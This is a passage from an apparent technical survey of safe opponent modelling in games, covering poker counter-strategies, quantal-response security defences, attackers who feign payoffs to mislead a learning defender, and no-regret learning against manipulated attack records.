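Its estimate for folding is therefore zero, however often he folds. More hands only make the program more confident in the wrong number.

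Guo's remedy is for the program to play some hands in a way that reveals more cards. It chooses only strategies whose guaranteed result is within a fixed margin of the equilibrium strategy's, so the margin holds however bad the data are. In a simulation of a million hands against an opponent who folded too often after the last card, the remedy increased the program's certifiable gain by 43%.

### Better than tossing a coin

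A coin toss is usually a poor way to limit risk. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, instead choose the strategy σ that solves

maximise u(σ, m) subject to u(σ, τ) ≥ v − ε for every τ

Here u is the player's expected payoff, m is the model of the opponent, τ is any strategy the opponent might play, and v is the payoff that a maximin strategy guarantees. The solution is an *ε-safe best response*, which does as well as possible against the model while risking at most ε.

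Rock-paper-scissors shows the advantage. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the model predicts that the opponent always plays Rock. A player who accepts a worst-case average loss of 1/3 per round could play Paper a third of the time and otherwise follow the equilibrium strategy of choosing uniformly at random. She then averages 1/3 per round if the model is right. If she instead plays Paper two-thirds of the time and Rock one-third, she averages 2/3 with the same worst-case loss. The first strategy does worse against Rock because it sometimes plays Scissors. The two-target game offers no such improvement, because the defender can adjust only her coverage of A.

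Finding ε-safe responses directly is too slow in large games. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a faster alternative, the *restricted Nash response*, which solves

maximise over σ: p · u(σ, m) + (1 − p) · min over τ of u(σ, τ)

The player assumes that her opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever is worst for her. At p = 0 she plays an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 she plays a full best response to the model. In the rock-paper-scissors example, she plays the mixture of Paper and Rock for any p between 1/3 and 2/3. In the two-target game, the defender plays her maximin strategy until p reaches 0.625 and then guards only A.

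Every restricted Nash response is also an ε-safe best response, with ε equal to its own exploitability. If another strategy were no more exploitable but earned more against the model, it would increase the first term without reducing the second, so the restricted response could not have been the maximum.

A program can compute the response by starting the game with a hidden coin toss that decides whether the opponent must follow the model. It then solves the new game as usual. This took Johanson and colleagues less than a day for a simplified version of two-player Texas Hold'em with 6.45 billion positions.

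### A poker tournament with the wrong opponents

Johanson and colleagues built responses to seven poker programs, typically after observing five million hands of each program's play. They chose p so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand in the simplified game. (A player who always folds loses 750.) Each response then played the program it was built for, as well as the other six and a near-equilibrium program, for which its model was wrong.

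The table gives average winnings calculated from the published results. The last two columns leave out the responses to two programs with very large faults because they would dominate the averages.

| Strategy | Correct model, all 7 | Wrong model, all 7 | Correct model, 5 of 7 | Wrong model, 5 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full best response | 563 | −152 | 145 | −54 |
| Restricted Nash response | 207 | 35 | 115 | 46 |
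| Near-equilibrium, same opponents | 64 | 55 | 63 | 55 |

For the five sounder programs, the restricted response kept about four-fifths of the full best response's winnings when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the restricted response won only about 9 less than equilibrium play, while the full best response lost money. On these averages, the restricted response is a better choice than equilibrium play if the model has more than about a 15% chance of being right. The full best response is better than equilibrium play only if that chance is above 57%. These thresholds apply to opponents that merely differ from the model, and an opponent that set out to exploit the response could do much more damage.

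Small errors in the model hurt the full best response too. Two of the seven programs used the same method and differed only in how long they had been trained. The full best response to one beat the other by 75, while the full best response to the other beat it by 106. With restricted responses, the figures were 105 and 111. A player who must also guard against a hostile opponent exploits general weaknesses, which similar programs are likely to share.

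Johanson and colleagues also gave a program four responses to choose from and let it favour whichever had been winning. They tested it in matches of 1,000 hands, including some against two public-competition programs that none of the responses had been built to counter. The program won more from these two than the near-equilibrium player did when it chose among restricted responses, but it did poorly against them when it chose among full best responses.

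### Trusting the model only where there is data

A restricted Nash response applies the same p everywhere, although a model is usually much better in some situations than in others. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) tested such responses against Orange, a slightly over-aggressive poker program that a perfect response could beat by only 28 thousandths of a bet per game. With a model built from a million observed games, the responses won more against the model as p rose, but markedly less against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable.

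The source of the data also mattered. When Orange played itself, it never reached some situations, so the model assumed by default that Orange would call in them. Restricted responses built from those games were useless. Johanson and Bowling got better data by making Orange play a program that called or raised at random and never folded. In security, the equivalent is varying coverage to see how an attacker reacts.

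Their *data-biased response* gives each decision point I its own level of trust. One version uses

P(I) = n / (n + s)

where n is the number of times the player has seen the opponent act at I, and s sets how cautious she is. In the modified game, the opponent must follow the model at I with probability P(I) and is otherwise free to do his worst. Where she has no observations, she assumes a perfect opponent.

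Johanson and Bowling prove that this response is optimal for a player who starts with up to s imaginary observations at each decision point, chosen to be as bad for her as possible. Suppose s is 6 in the two-target game and the attacker has hit A in eight of ten attacks. Six imaginary attacks on B would bring the count to eight each, so the defender has no reason to depart from her maximin strategy. After 16 hits on A in 20 attacks, adding the same six to B makes the count 16 to 10, so she guards A.

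This version did not overfit in the tests against Orange, and neither did two others. One ignored the model at any decision point with fewer than ten observations, and the other increased its trust in the model steadily over the first ten. A fourth version, which trusted the model fully after one observation, did overfit. With only 100 or 1,000 games, the version that steadily increased its trust gained little, but it became only marginally more exploitable except at its highest setting. It could also make some use of the games in which Orange played itself.

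### Risking only what the opponent has given away

All these methods use a fixed allowance for risk. In a repeated game, a player can adjust the allowance to her results. McCracken and Bowling update it after each round by the rule

ε(t+1) = ε(t) + f(t+1) + u(σ(t), a(t)) − v

where a(t) is the opponent's latest action. The allowance grows when her strategy does better than maximin and shrinks when it does worse. The term f(t) = β/t adds a smaller amount each round, where β is the most she could lose in one round relative to v. The first allowance is f(1), which equals β, so at the start she may play any strategy. Her total expected loss relative to maximin can never exceed the sum of the f(t) terms. In rock-paper-scissors, β is 1, so the limit over 1,000 rounds is about 7.5. Averaged over an endless game, it falls to zero.

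McCracken and Bowling tested the rule on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, each of which tried to predict its opponents. They added the rule to one program at a time and ran 50 tournaments, with 1,000 rounds in every match. Fifteen programs scored significantly better with the rule, and none scored significantly worse. Five had negative totals without the rule, and all five had positive totals with it. The competition's one random player, which used the equilibrium strategy, came 20th of 25. In this tournament, predicting opponents therefore usually scored better than equilibrium play, and limiting the risk helped the weaker predictors without significantly hurting the stronger ones.

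*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) gives algorithms that avoid any such risk at the start of play. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains the idea in terms of *gifts*, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against an equilibrium strategy. The player keeps a running balance k of the gifts she has received, starting from zero. Each round, she computes the best response to her model and plays it only if its exploitability is no more than k. Otherwise she plays an equilibrium strategy. If hidden cards leave several explanations for what the opponent did, she counts only the smallest gift consistent with what she saw. Her expected total payoff then never falls below what maximin guarantees, even in a short game.

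The two-target game has no gifts, because maximin loses 0.5 wherever the attacker strikes. But suppose there is also a minor target C, where the defender loses only 0.2 if attacked. She leaves it unguarded and keeps her coverage of A and B at one half each. Each attack on C then puts her 0.3 ahead of maximin's worst case. After two such attacks she is 0.6 ahead, so she can guard only A for a day, which risks losing 0.5 more than maximin would. If the attacker hits B that day, she has lost 1.4 over three attacks, still less than maximin's worst case of 1.5.

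Without C, she would have to play maximin for ever, even against an attacker with an obvious habit. If she is willing to risk a small fixed stake, she can start exploiting the habit and deviate further from maximin as her gains grow. A stake of 0.1 lets her cover A with probability 0.6. A hit on A doubles the stake and a hit on B wipes it out, so she should risk only part of it each time.

Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best of Both Worlds* that a similar trade-off is possible for a player who sees only her own payoffs. Their algorithm applies when the safe strategy uses every available action. Its expected total payoff is at most a constant below the safe strategy's, however long the game lasts. Its shortfall from the best fixed strategy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round approaches zero.

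In very large games, nobody can compute an exact equilibrium to use as the safe strategy, so Jeary and Turrini replace v with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy. The player is then guaranteed that learning won't lower her worst-case payoff below that level.

### Averaging over possible attackers

Planning for the worst possible attack can be too cautious in a security game, because that attack may be against the attacker's own interests. With coverage (0.7, 0.3) in the two-target game, the defender's worst case is an attack on B, where she loses 0.7. But attacking B is worth 0.7 to the attacker and attacking A is worth 0.9, so a rational attacker would choose A, and she would lose only 0.3. For such games, Damer and Gini propose a response that weighs the predicted behaviour against that of an opponent who best-responds for his own benefit. A separate safety margin limits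 the worst-case loss.

Adversarial risk analysis goes further and does without both the equilibrium and the worst enemy. The defender first states her uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs, beliefs and way of choosing as probabilities. For a given coverage c, she draws many possible attackers from these probabilities, works out what each would do, and counts the attacks on each target. This gives a forecast π_i(c) for every target i. She then solves

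minimise over c: Σ_i π_i(c) · ℓ_i(c)

where ℓ_i(c) is her expected loss from an attack on i. The attacker need not be rational or know what she is doing, as long as she can describe how he might choose.

This is useful when two models fit the same record. For example, the habit model and quantal response both fit 80 hits on A in 100 attacks at equal coverage. If the defender thinks the two models are equally likely, her best coverage of A is about 0.73. Her expected loss is then 0.36 if the habit is real and 0.49 if the attacker is quantal, compared with 0.50 under maximin. If she had trusted the habit model alone and guarded only A, her expected loss would have been 0.20 if the habit was real but 0.80 if the attacker was quantal.

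Ganzfried and Sun similarly argue for using a full distribution over an opponent's strategies, because a single estimate is very unlikely to be exactly right. But averaging protects the defender only against attackers she has considered. At coverage 0.73, she would lose 0.73 per attack to someone who always attacks B, and the calculation doesn't limit that loss. A restricted Nash response reserves some probability for attackers she hasn't considered.

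### Decoys and tied targets

Rahman and colleagues ran the most extensive recent test of a defence that models the attacker's errors wrongly. Their defender places a decoy on one of 8 or 16 machines, some of which are identical copies, and the attacker chooses a machine. The payoffs come from public severity scores for real software flaws. Two versions of the scoring system and two network sizes give four games. The defence that stands in for a learned one is a *quantal Stackelberg equilibrium*, the defender's best public commitment against a quantal attacker. The defender assumes a value of λ instead of fitting one to attacks.

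Its advantage comes mainly from ties. Suppose the Stackelberg strategy leaves the attacker indifferent among a set T of best targets, and let D_t be the defender's payoff if he attacks target t. A quantal attacker is equally likely to choose any of the tied targets. If another target is worth η less to him, its probability is only exp(−λη) times that of a tied one, which vanishes as λ grows. A nearly rational attacker therefore divides his attacks evenly over T, and the defender gets the average of the D_t. Stackelberg planning promises her the largest D_t, because it assumes he breaks ties in her favour. It overstates her payoff by

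Δ = max D_t − average D_t

In the two-target game, the tied payoffs are −0.25 and −0.75, so Δ is 0.25.

Ties are common because the Stackelberg solver adjusts the defence until the attacker is about to switch targets. In the 16-machine game under version 3 of the scores, five machines tied. The predicted payoff was −76.92, but two of the five gave the defender about −78.2. If the other three gave her the predicted payoff, the average across the five is −77.43, which agrees with the −77.41 to −77.45 that the strategy earned in simulation. Under version 2, nine machines tied, with payoffs from −63.1 to −91.7. The strategy earned about −80 instead of the predicted −63.1, only about 4 points better than placing decoys at random.

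The usual remedy, a slight shift that makes the attacker prefer the right target, works only if he is nearly rational. To make him nine times as likely to attack A as B, the defender in the two-target game needs a utility difference of about 2.2/λ. At λ = 10, she can achieve this by reducing coverage of A from 0.75 to 0.695, but at λ = 1 she would have to reduce it to 0.2, which leaves A too exposed for the shift to be worthwhile. Rahman and colleagues did not include a slightly shifted Stackelberg defence among their baselines, so their results don't show how much of the advantage against nearly rational attackers this remedy would have achieved.

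They paired six assumed values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, with the same six true values in each of the four games. The quantal defence did better than the Stackelberg defence in all 144 cases. In the 16-machine game under version 3, its advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points and averaged 0.19. Even a badly wrong λ did no harm there, because every quantal defence accounted for the tie. Averaging over all six values of λ, as in adversarial risk analysis, gave a mean payoff only 0.03 higher than assuming λ = 2.

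A more rational attacker was not always more dangerous. In the 8-machine game under version 3, the defender's best achievable payoff was −47.34 at λ = 0.1, fell to −51.19 at λ = 0.5, and then rose towards the Stackelberg value of −48.94 as λ increased further.

### Gains of 46% to 175%

Rahman and colleagues also report that the quantal defence improved the defender's payoff by 46% to 175%. These figures come from 25 variants of the 16-machine game with different rewards, penalties and costs, not from the 144 cases. For each variant, Rahman and colleagues averaged each defence's payoff over four values of λ and divided the difference between the two averages by the size of the Stackelberg average.

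The results for the individual games imply much smaller percentages. Under version 3, the gain is 0.19 on a loss of about 77.4, or 0.25%. Under version 2, the result improves from about −80 to −65.5, or roughly 18%. Yet the 25 variants include the standard reward for trapping an attacker. The reported gain is 77% at a lower reward and rises steadily as the reward increases, so it must be above 77% at the standard one. Rahman and colleagues rescaled the payoffs separately for each variant, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but the published numbers are not enough to reproduce the reported percentages.

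A percentage is a poor measure here because the payoffs have no natural zero. Adding 77 to all the defender's payoffs would change nobody's choices, but the same 0.19-point gain would become 43% instead of 0.25%. The differences in points are more informative, and they show a tiny benefit under version 3 and a large one under version 2, where the tied machines differed much more in value to the defender.

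### When perfect-rationality planning does better

Rahman and colleagues then kept the defence for λ = 2 and tested it against 18 attackers, most of whom did not follow the quantal formula. It did better than the Stackelberg defence against 12, about the same against two and worse against four. It did better, for example, when the attacker's errors followed a bell curve. Its largest advantage, 1.08 points, was against the kind of attacker that MATCH is designed to withstand, one who chose whichever of his nearly optimal targets was worst for the defender.

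The four losses were between 0.12 and 0.24 points. Three were to attackers who usually chose a single best target and otherwise chose completely at random. The fourth was to an attacker who chose the best target on the assumption that the decoys were spread evenly. He happened to pick the target that the Stackelberg defence was designed to make him pick, so the defence earned exactly its predicted payoff. The formula for the other three attackers doesn't specify how they choose among tied targets, and the results against them might change if they broke ties against the defender.

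Stackelberg planning can also do better in the two-target game. If the attacker is perfectly rational and hits A when indifferent, the Stackelberg coverage loses 0.25, while the best coverage for λ = 10 loses 0.32 and the best for λ = 1 loses 0.375. The last two lose more because they guard against mistakes this attacker does not make.

In all these simulations, the defender knew exactly what each machine was worth to the attacker. Planning for noisy choices offers much less protection if she is wrong about his payoffs. Suppose B is worth 2 to the attacker in the two-target game, but the defender thinks it is worth 1. A rational attacker switches to B once coverage of A exceeds 0.6. She then loses 0.75 with the Stackelberg coverage and 0.68 with the quantal coverage for λ = 10, but still only 0.50 with maximin.

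## Theorems on attackers who mislead the learner

A rational attacker who knows that the defender is studying him will choose his attacks partly for what they teach her.

### Feigning another set of payoffs

Gan and colleagues analyse an attacker who answers every query as if he had different payoffs. In the two-target game, A is worth 3 to him and B is worth 1. Suppose he behaves as though A were also worth 1. He then always attacks the less protected target, even when he would gain more by attacking A. Using binary search, the defender finds that he switches targets when A's coverage is 0.5 instead of 0.75, so she settles on (1/2, 1/2). An attacker with the imitated payoffs would be indifferent at that coverage, so he can attack A without revealing his true payoffs. His expected gain per attack is 1.5 instead of 0.75, and her expected loss is 0.5 instead of 0.25.

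The attacker loses very little by this lie. Over a seven-query search, an honest attacker gains about 6.24 in total and the deceiver about 4.99. Each later attack earns the deceiver an extra 0.75, so he is ahead after two.

Gan and colleagues leave the defender's losses during the search out of their model, reasoning that the search is short and the learned defence stays in place for a long time. They also assume that the attacker never stops pretending, so the defender cannot tell him from one who really values A and B equally. One conference reviewer of the paper doubted that real defenders learn first and act on the result later, as the model requires.

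### Why the best lie leads to maximin

The coverage in this example is the defender's maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues prove that a lie that leads the defender to play maximin is optimal for the attacker, whatever his true payoffs. He can feign any payoffs under which he prefers a successful attack to a failed one at every target.

The proof first shows that he can always bring this about by pretending that the game is zero-sum, which makes the maximin strategy her best commitment. If that strategy gives every target some but not full protection, the type he pretends to be is indifferent among all the targets, so he can attack whichever he actually prefers.

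No other lie does better. To gain more from a target than he would under maximin, the attacker needs the defender to cover it less than maximin does. If he attacked there, she would then lose more than her maximin loss. But she expects that attack, because the feigned type would make it, and she would never choose a defence that she expects to do worse than maximin. In the two-target game, he can gain more than 1.5 from A only if she covers it less than half the time, and she would then expect to lose more than 0.5.

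Gan and colleagues also show that when the maximin strategy partly protects every target, every optimal lie by the attacker leads the defender to play that strategy. She can't avoid this by considering only plausible attacker types unless she excludes the zero-sum type, and it is hard to rule out an attacker whose interests are directly opposed to hers.

A defender who believes what she learns therefore ends up with a strategy she could have computed from her own payoffs. In the seven-query example, the search also lowers her payoff by about 0.49 compared with playing maximin from the start. But the defence she learns is no worse than maximin, because an attacker who keeps up the pretence makes the attack she has planned for.

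She loses this protection if he stops pretending. Suppose he pretends that A is worth 1 to him and B is worth 9. She learns to play (0.1, 0.9). He then attacks A, so he gains 2.7 and she loses 0.9. She will notice the lie at once, but a terrorist may need only one attack.

### Deception outside security games

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to any finite game in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. It proves that a follower can bring about an outcome by feigning payoffs if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least her maximin payoff. The follower can compute the best payoffs to feign in polynomial time. The leader can't expose him by checking his answers for consistency, because they all follow from a single set of feigned payoffs.

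The follower can gain a great deal by misleading the leader. In a game adapted from their example, the leader earns 1 if she plays Up and the follower plays Left, and nothing otherwise. Right always pays the follower 0.01, while Left pays him 1 if she plays Down and nothing if she plays Up. Against an honest follower, she plays Up 99% of the time and earns 0.99, while he earns 0.01. If he pretends that Right is worth 0.99 to him, she can get him to play Left only by playing Up at most 1% of the time, so she earns 0.01 and he earns 0.99.

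In general games, however, the follower's best lie need not reduce the leader to her maximin payoff, and it can even help her. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to like mutual cooperation. The leader then feels safe committing to cooperate, and each gets −1 instead of −2. If she can randomise, the pretence has to be slight. With the feigned payoff in this example, she would do best to cooperate only half the time, and he would gain nothing by lying.

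### Choosing a response to each lie in advance

The attacker gains by lying because the defender always best-responds to what she has learned. Gan and colleagues propose that she instead commit to a *policy*, which specifies, for each type she might learn, a coverage and a target she will steer that type towards.

In the two-target game, suppose the defender announces that if the attacker seems to value A and B equally, she will cover A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.49, leaving the guard unused the remaining 1% of the time. An attacker who really values them equally will hit B. One who prefers A but pretends otherwise must also hit B, which gains him 0.51 instead of 1.5. He does better to reveal his preference and gain 0.75. If these are the only two possible types, the defender loses 0.25 against the one who prefers A and 0.51 against the other, compared with 0.5 against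 both if she believes everything she sees.

The attacker has more ways to lie when there are more types he could claim to be. If he could claim that A is worth 1.01 to him, he would face almost the same coverage and could go back to attacking A. Or suppose there is a third possible type of attacker, who gains 1 from A and 3 from B. Steering the indifferent type towards B gives this third attacker a reason to pose as indifferent, and steering it towards A gives the first attacker the same reason.

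The defender can deal with the third attacker by tossing a coin to decide which target to leave slightly less protected. Anyone who poses as indifferent must then attack his less valuable target half the time, so the first and third attackers would gain only about 1.02 by lying. If she covers their favourite target with probability 0.65 when they reveal it, they gain 1.05 and have no reason to lie. She then loses 0.35 against each of them, which is more than the 0.25 she would lose if she could see their payoffs but less than the 0.5 she would lose to their lies.

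The defender has to keep her promise even after an attacker has revealed that he prefers A. She could then lose less by raising A's coverage from 0.65 to 0.74, but if attackers expect her to do that, they will lie from the start.

### Measuring and computing a good policy

Comparing policies by the defender's payoff against the worst possible attacker type doesn't work here, because believing every lie would count as optimal. That policy guarantees her the maximin payoff, and no policy can earn her more than that against a zero-sum attacker.

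Gan and colleagues instead compare her payoff against each type with what she would have earned had that type been honest:

efficiency = minimum over types θ of (payoff against θ under the policy) / (payoff against an honest θ)

They first shift all the payoffs so that none is negative. With the two original types and 1 added to each of her payoffs, the efficiency is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67, for believing everything and 0.98 for the 0.49 policy. The reviewer who doubted the separate learning phase also called this measure somewhat ad hoc. Like the percentage gains that Rahman and colleagues report, it depends on where zero is set. If 10 were added instead of 1, believing everything would score 0.97.

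To find the best policy for a finite list of types, their algorithm uses binary search to find the highest efficiency that any policy can reach. To check whether an efficiency is reachable, it goes through the types in descending order of what the defender would earn against each in an honest game. For each type, it finds the lowest coverage of each target at which an attack there would leave the defender with the required share of her honest payoff and would not tempt any earlier type to imitate this one. The algorithm can ignore later types that imitate earlier ones, because they give her at least the required share of a larger payoff.

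The resulting policy makes honesty the best choice for every type. With 5,000 types and 500 targets, the computation took about eight minutes.

This efficiency relies on the structure of security games. For general games, Gan, Xu and colleagues assume each type has a known probability and seek the policy with the highest average payoff. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/k of the best average payoff when there are k types. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may randomise among responses, as in the coin-toss policy, and the policy must make honesty optimal for every type.

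Their paper also shows when a record that may contain lies is useful. In one example, a ranger guards two areas against a poacher who is equally likely to be either of two types, with payoffs that depend on black-market prices. If poachers were honest, she would earn 0.25 on average by learning the type and responding to it. But one type gains by imitating the other, which reduces her average to 0. Ignoring the record and using the best single coverage for both types also gives her 0. With a policy that removes the incentive to lie, she gets 0.2475.

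In another example, learning without such a policy is much worse than not learning. The leader earns 0.5 on average by committing to one fixed action. If she tailors her action to what she has learned, one type imitates the other, and her payoff falls to a value that can be arbitrarily close to zero. This is still no worse than maximin, which guarantees almost nothing in this game. A defender who knows how likely each type is should therefore compare learning with her best fixed commitment as well as with maximin.

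### Adding noise on purpose

The defender can't use the algorithm for a finite list if the attacker could have any payoffs, so Gan and colleagues suggest a heuristic based on quantal response. The defender finds the Stackelberg coverage for the type she has learned, which usually leaves that type indifferent among several targets. She then chooses among the tied targets by the quantal response formula, with her own payoffs in place of his and a parameter φ in place of λ, rather than always steering him to the one she likes best. The larger φ is, the more strongly she favours the targets that suit her. An honest attacker loses nothing, because the tied targets are worth the same to him, but a liar may be steered away from the one he lied in order to attack.

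In the two-target game with φ = 10, the attacker does best against this policy by pretending that A is worth about 1.3 times as much as B, rather than by pretending to be zero-sum. Lying is still profitable, but the noise reduces his gain to about 1.15 per attack, compared with 1.5 against a defender who believes everything. The defender's loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.46.

Gan and colleagues tested both approaches on randomly generated games, typically with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 attacker types. When all the types were random, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. When the list also included the zero-sum type, ignoring deception sharply reduced her efficiency, while the optimal policy sometimes earned her nearly as much as she would get if attackers were honest. The quantal policy usually fell in between. The second set of results is more relevant to a real defender,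 who can seldom be sure that no attacker is zero-sum. But in all these games the defender knew the full list of possible types, which one reviewer considered a very restrictive assumption.

### Impatient attackers and limited lies

A lie usually lowers the attacker's payoff now and raises it later, so the defender can make lying less attractive by reacting slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) studies attackers who value a payoff in the next round at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. The defender runs the kind of search used against honest attackers, but acts on the attacker's responses only in delayed batches.

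Suppose γ is 0.9 in the two-target game and the defender covers A with probability 0.625. The attacker gives up 0.5 if he hits B instead of A. Once the defender responds to this lie, it earns him at most an extra 0.75 per round for ever. If she responds after D rounds, the present value of that gain is at most 7.5 × 0.9^D, which is less than 0.5 once D reaches 26. Small lies can still benefit him, because near coverage 0.75 he gives up almost nothing by hitting the wrong target. The search therefore has to tolerate small errors in his answers.

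With n targets and T rounds, the defender's total shortfall from the Stackelberg payoff is then on the order of

n log T + 1/(1 − γ)

ignoring some smaller factors. This is a tiny amount per round in a long game, unless the attacker is so patient that 1/(1 − γ) is comparable to T. Delay is thus a good defence against a poacher who needs money this month and a poor one against an intelligence service.

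A limit on how much the attacker can distort the data also helps. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a game with quadratic costs and random noise in which the follower has a limited budget for manipulation. It derives a minimum loss for any learning leader and shows that a simple learning rule achieves the same order of loss if the follower is approximately rational. In one example, the manipulation helps the leader because it partly cancels a bias in her estimates.

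### No-regret learning

The defender can also judge her defence by its results, without working out what the attacker wants. Her *regret* after T rounds is the total payoff of the best fixed coverage in hindsight, minus the total she earned. A no-regret algorithm makes regret grow more slowly than T, so her average regret per round approaches zero.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, prove such a guarantee for a game in which the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits can change in any way from round to round. The attackers may base these changes on everything that has happened so far, but not on the random numbers the defender is about to draw. Each round, she adds random noise to her counts of past attackers and plays the best coverage for the altered counts. At the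 end of the round, she learns which types she faced. Her expected regret is at most

4CF√(K(F + 1)T)

where C is the largest number of attackers in a round, F is the most targets one attacker can hit, and K is the number of types. This covers an attacker who feigns a different type every day, as long as each type is on her list and he acts the part that day.

For a single attacker of known type who hits one or two targets, the limit on regret is about 13.9√T. That is 0.44 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.044 after 100,000, when each attack is worth between −1 and 1 to the defender. A poaching season is too short for the guarantee to be much use, though actual regret may be far below the limit. Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on √T growth in general. A second algorithm achieves the same growth when the defender sees only the total number of attacks on each target,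 but only if the sequence of attackers is fixed before the game begins.

### What happens without the noise

The random noise is essential. Without it, a defender who plays the best response to past attack frequencies can be misled, and Chen and colleagues construct sequences of attacks that make her regret grow in proportion to T. In the simplest one, a single type of attacker hits either one target or two, and the defender has two sensible defences. The table gives her payoff in each case.

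| Defence | He hits one target | He hits both |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard target 2 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Guard target 2 two-thirds of the time, target 1 otherwise | 7/12 | 1/2 |

The record of past rounds favours always guarding target 2 if the attacker has hit both targets in more than 10/13 of them. He repeats a 13-round cycle, hitting one target in rounds 2, 6 and 10 and both in all the others. Just before each of those three rounds, the record tips in favour of always guarding target 2, which is the wrong choice when he hits only one target. The record then favours the other defence while he goes back to hitting both. The two defences are tied in round 1, and the defender makes the wrong choice in every other round of the cycle.

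She would earn 6.75 per cycle by sticking to either defence, but she earns at most 4.5 by switching between them. Tossing a coin each round would also earn her 6.75 on average. Similar cycles work when the attacker's type changes as well as the number of targets, and when two attackers act at once. These cycles don't defeat the noisy algorithm, because the attacker can't tell which defence she will choose when the record is nearly balanced.

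In Chen and colleagues' simulation of the single-type case, a competing method that ignored the number of targets outperformed their algorithm because it happened to settle on the second defence. They dismiss this as a quirk of the construction. Even so, a no-regret algorithm can do worse than a fixed defence over any given stretch of play, since it guarantees only that the gap will grow slowly.

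### What hindsight leaves out

A defender can have zero regret even when an attacker successfully deceives her. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game always pretends to value A and B equally. The best fixed coverage against that type is (1/2, 1/2), so if she plays it every round, her regret is zero. But she loses 0.5 per round, and a policy that gave the attacker a reason to be honest could have reduced this to 0.25. Regret doesn't include this difference because it is calculated with the sequence of types held fixed. It accounts for how the attacker in each round would have responded to a different coverage, but not for the possibility that he would have stopped lying.

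Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a stricter measure called *policy regret*. It compares the learner's total earnings with what she would have earned by playing another strategy from the start, with the opponent reacting to it throughout. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) says that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

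Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee slow-growing policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. For example, an attacker might decide on the first day, based on where he finds the guard, whether to leave the defender alone or attack her for ever. If she guesses wrong that day, nothing she learns later will help. Arora and colleagues also show how to convert any algorithm with slow-growing ordinary regret into one with slow-growing policy regret when the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds. The defender can, for instance, keep each defence in place long enough for the attacker to forget the previous one.

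An opponent who knows the learning algorithm may be able to do more than hide his payoffs. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls an algorithm *manipulable* if, in some game, a leader can keep earning more than the Stackelberg value against a follower who learns with it. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) finds that UCB, a popular algorithm that picks whichever action has the highest plausible average reward, is manipulable. The leader first rewards one of the learner's actions until its average reward looks good, then switches to a strategy that exploits the learner while he keeps choosing that action.

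For games whose payoffs meet certain conditions, though not for all games, the paper proves that this earns her more than the Stackelberg value. UCB is easy to mislead because its usual guarantees assume that each action's average reward stays the same. A defender who used it to choose patrols would be assuming this even though the attacker can change his behaviour at any time.

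## Simulated games with a partly falsified attack record

Gan and colleagues study a lone attacker who makes every attack in the record, so he can feign almost any payoffs. In a park with many poachers, a deceiver lays only some of the snares that rangers find, and the other poachers act honestly. The harm the deceiver can do depends on his share of the attacks and on the kind of model the defender fits.

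### A threshold for switching targets

Suppose that in the two-target game a group of honest attackers hit A with probability p out of habit, and one deceiver adds attacks on B. If a share ε of all recorded attacks are his, A's share of the record is p(1 − ε). A defender who best-responds to these frequencies guards A all the time as long as

p(1 − ε) > 1/2

With p = 0.8, this means ε must be below 0.375. If the record contains 100 honest attacks, 80 of them on A, the deceiver needs 61 attacks on B to make her guard B instead.

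The table shows the results of the next stage, in which the honest attackers behave as before and the deceiver attacks whichever target the defender has left unguarded. Losses are averages over all attacks.

| Deceptive share | Recorded attacks on A | Target guarded | Loss she expects | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | A | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 64% | A | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.37 | 50.4% | A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
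| 0.38 | 49.6% | B | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 40% | B | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Below the threshold, guarding A still loses less than maximin, which loses 0.5. The false attacks also don't distort the defender's estimate of her loss, because the deceiver keeps attacking B once she leaves it unguarded. Above the threshold, she loses an average of 0.8 to each honest attack and 1 to each of the deceiver's.

Falsifying the record can benefit the attacker. If the defender covered A and B equally while collecting the record, each false attack on B earned him 0.5 instead of the 1.5 he expected from A. Afterwards, he gains 3 from each attack on A, instead of the 1 he would have gained from B if she had guarded A. He therefore makes up the loss from 61 false attacks after 31 attacks on A.

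A defender who knows that at most a share ε of the record is false can avoid this mistake. In the worst case, all the false attacks are on A, so she can be sure that honest attackers favour A only if A's share of the record exceeds (1 + ε)/2. With ε = 0.2, more than 60% of the recorded attacks must be on A. If neither target passes this test, she can play maximin.

### One λ for all the attackers

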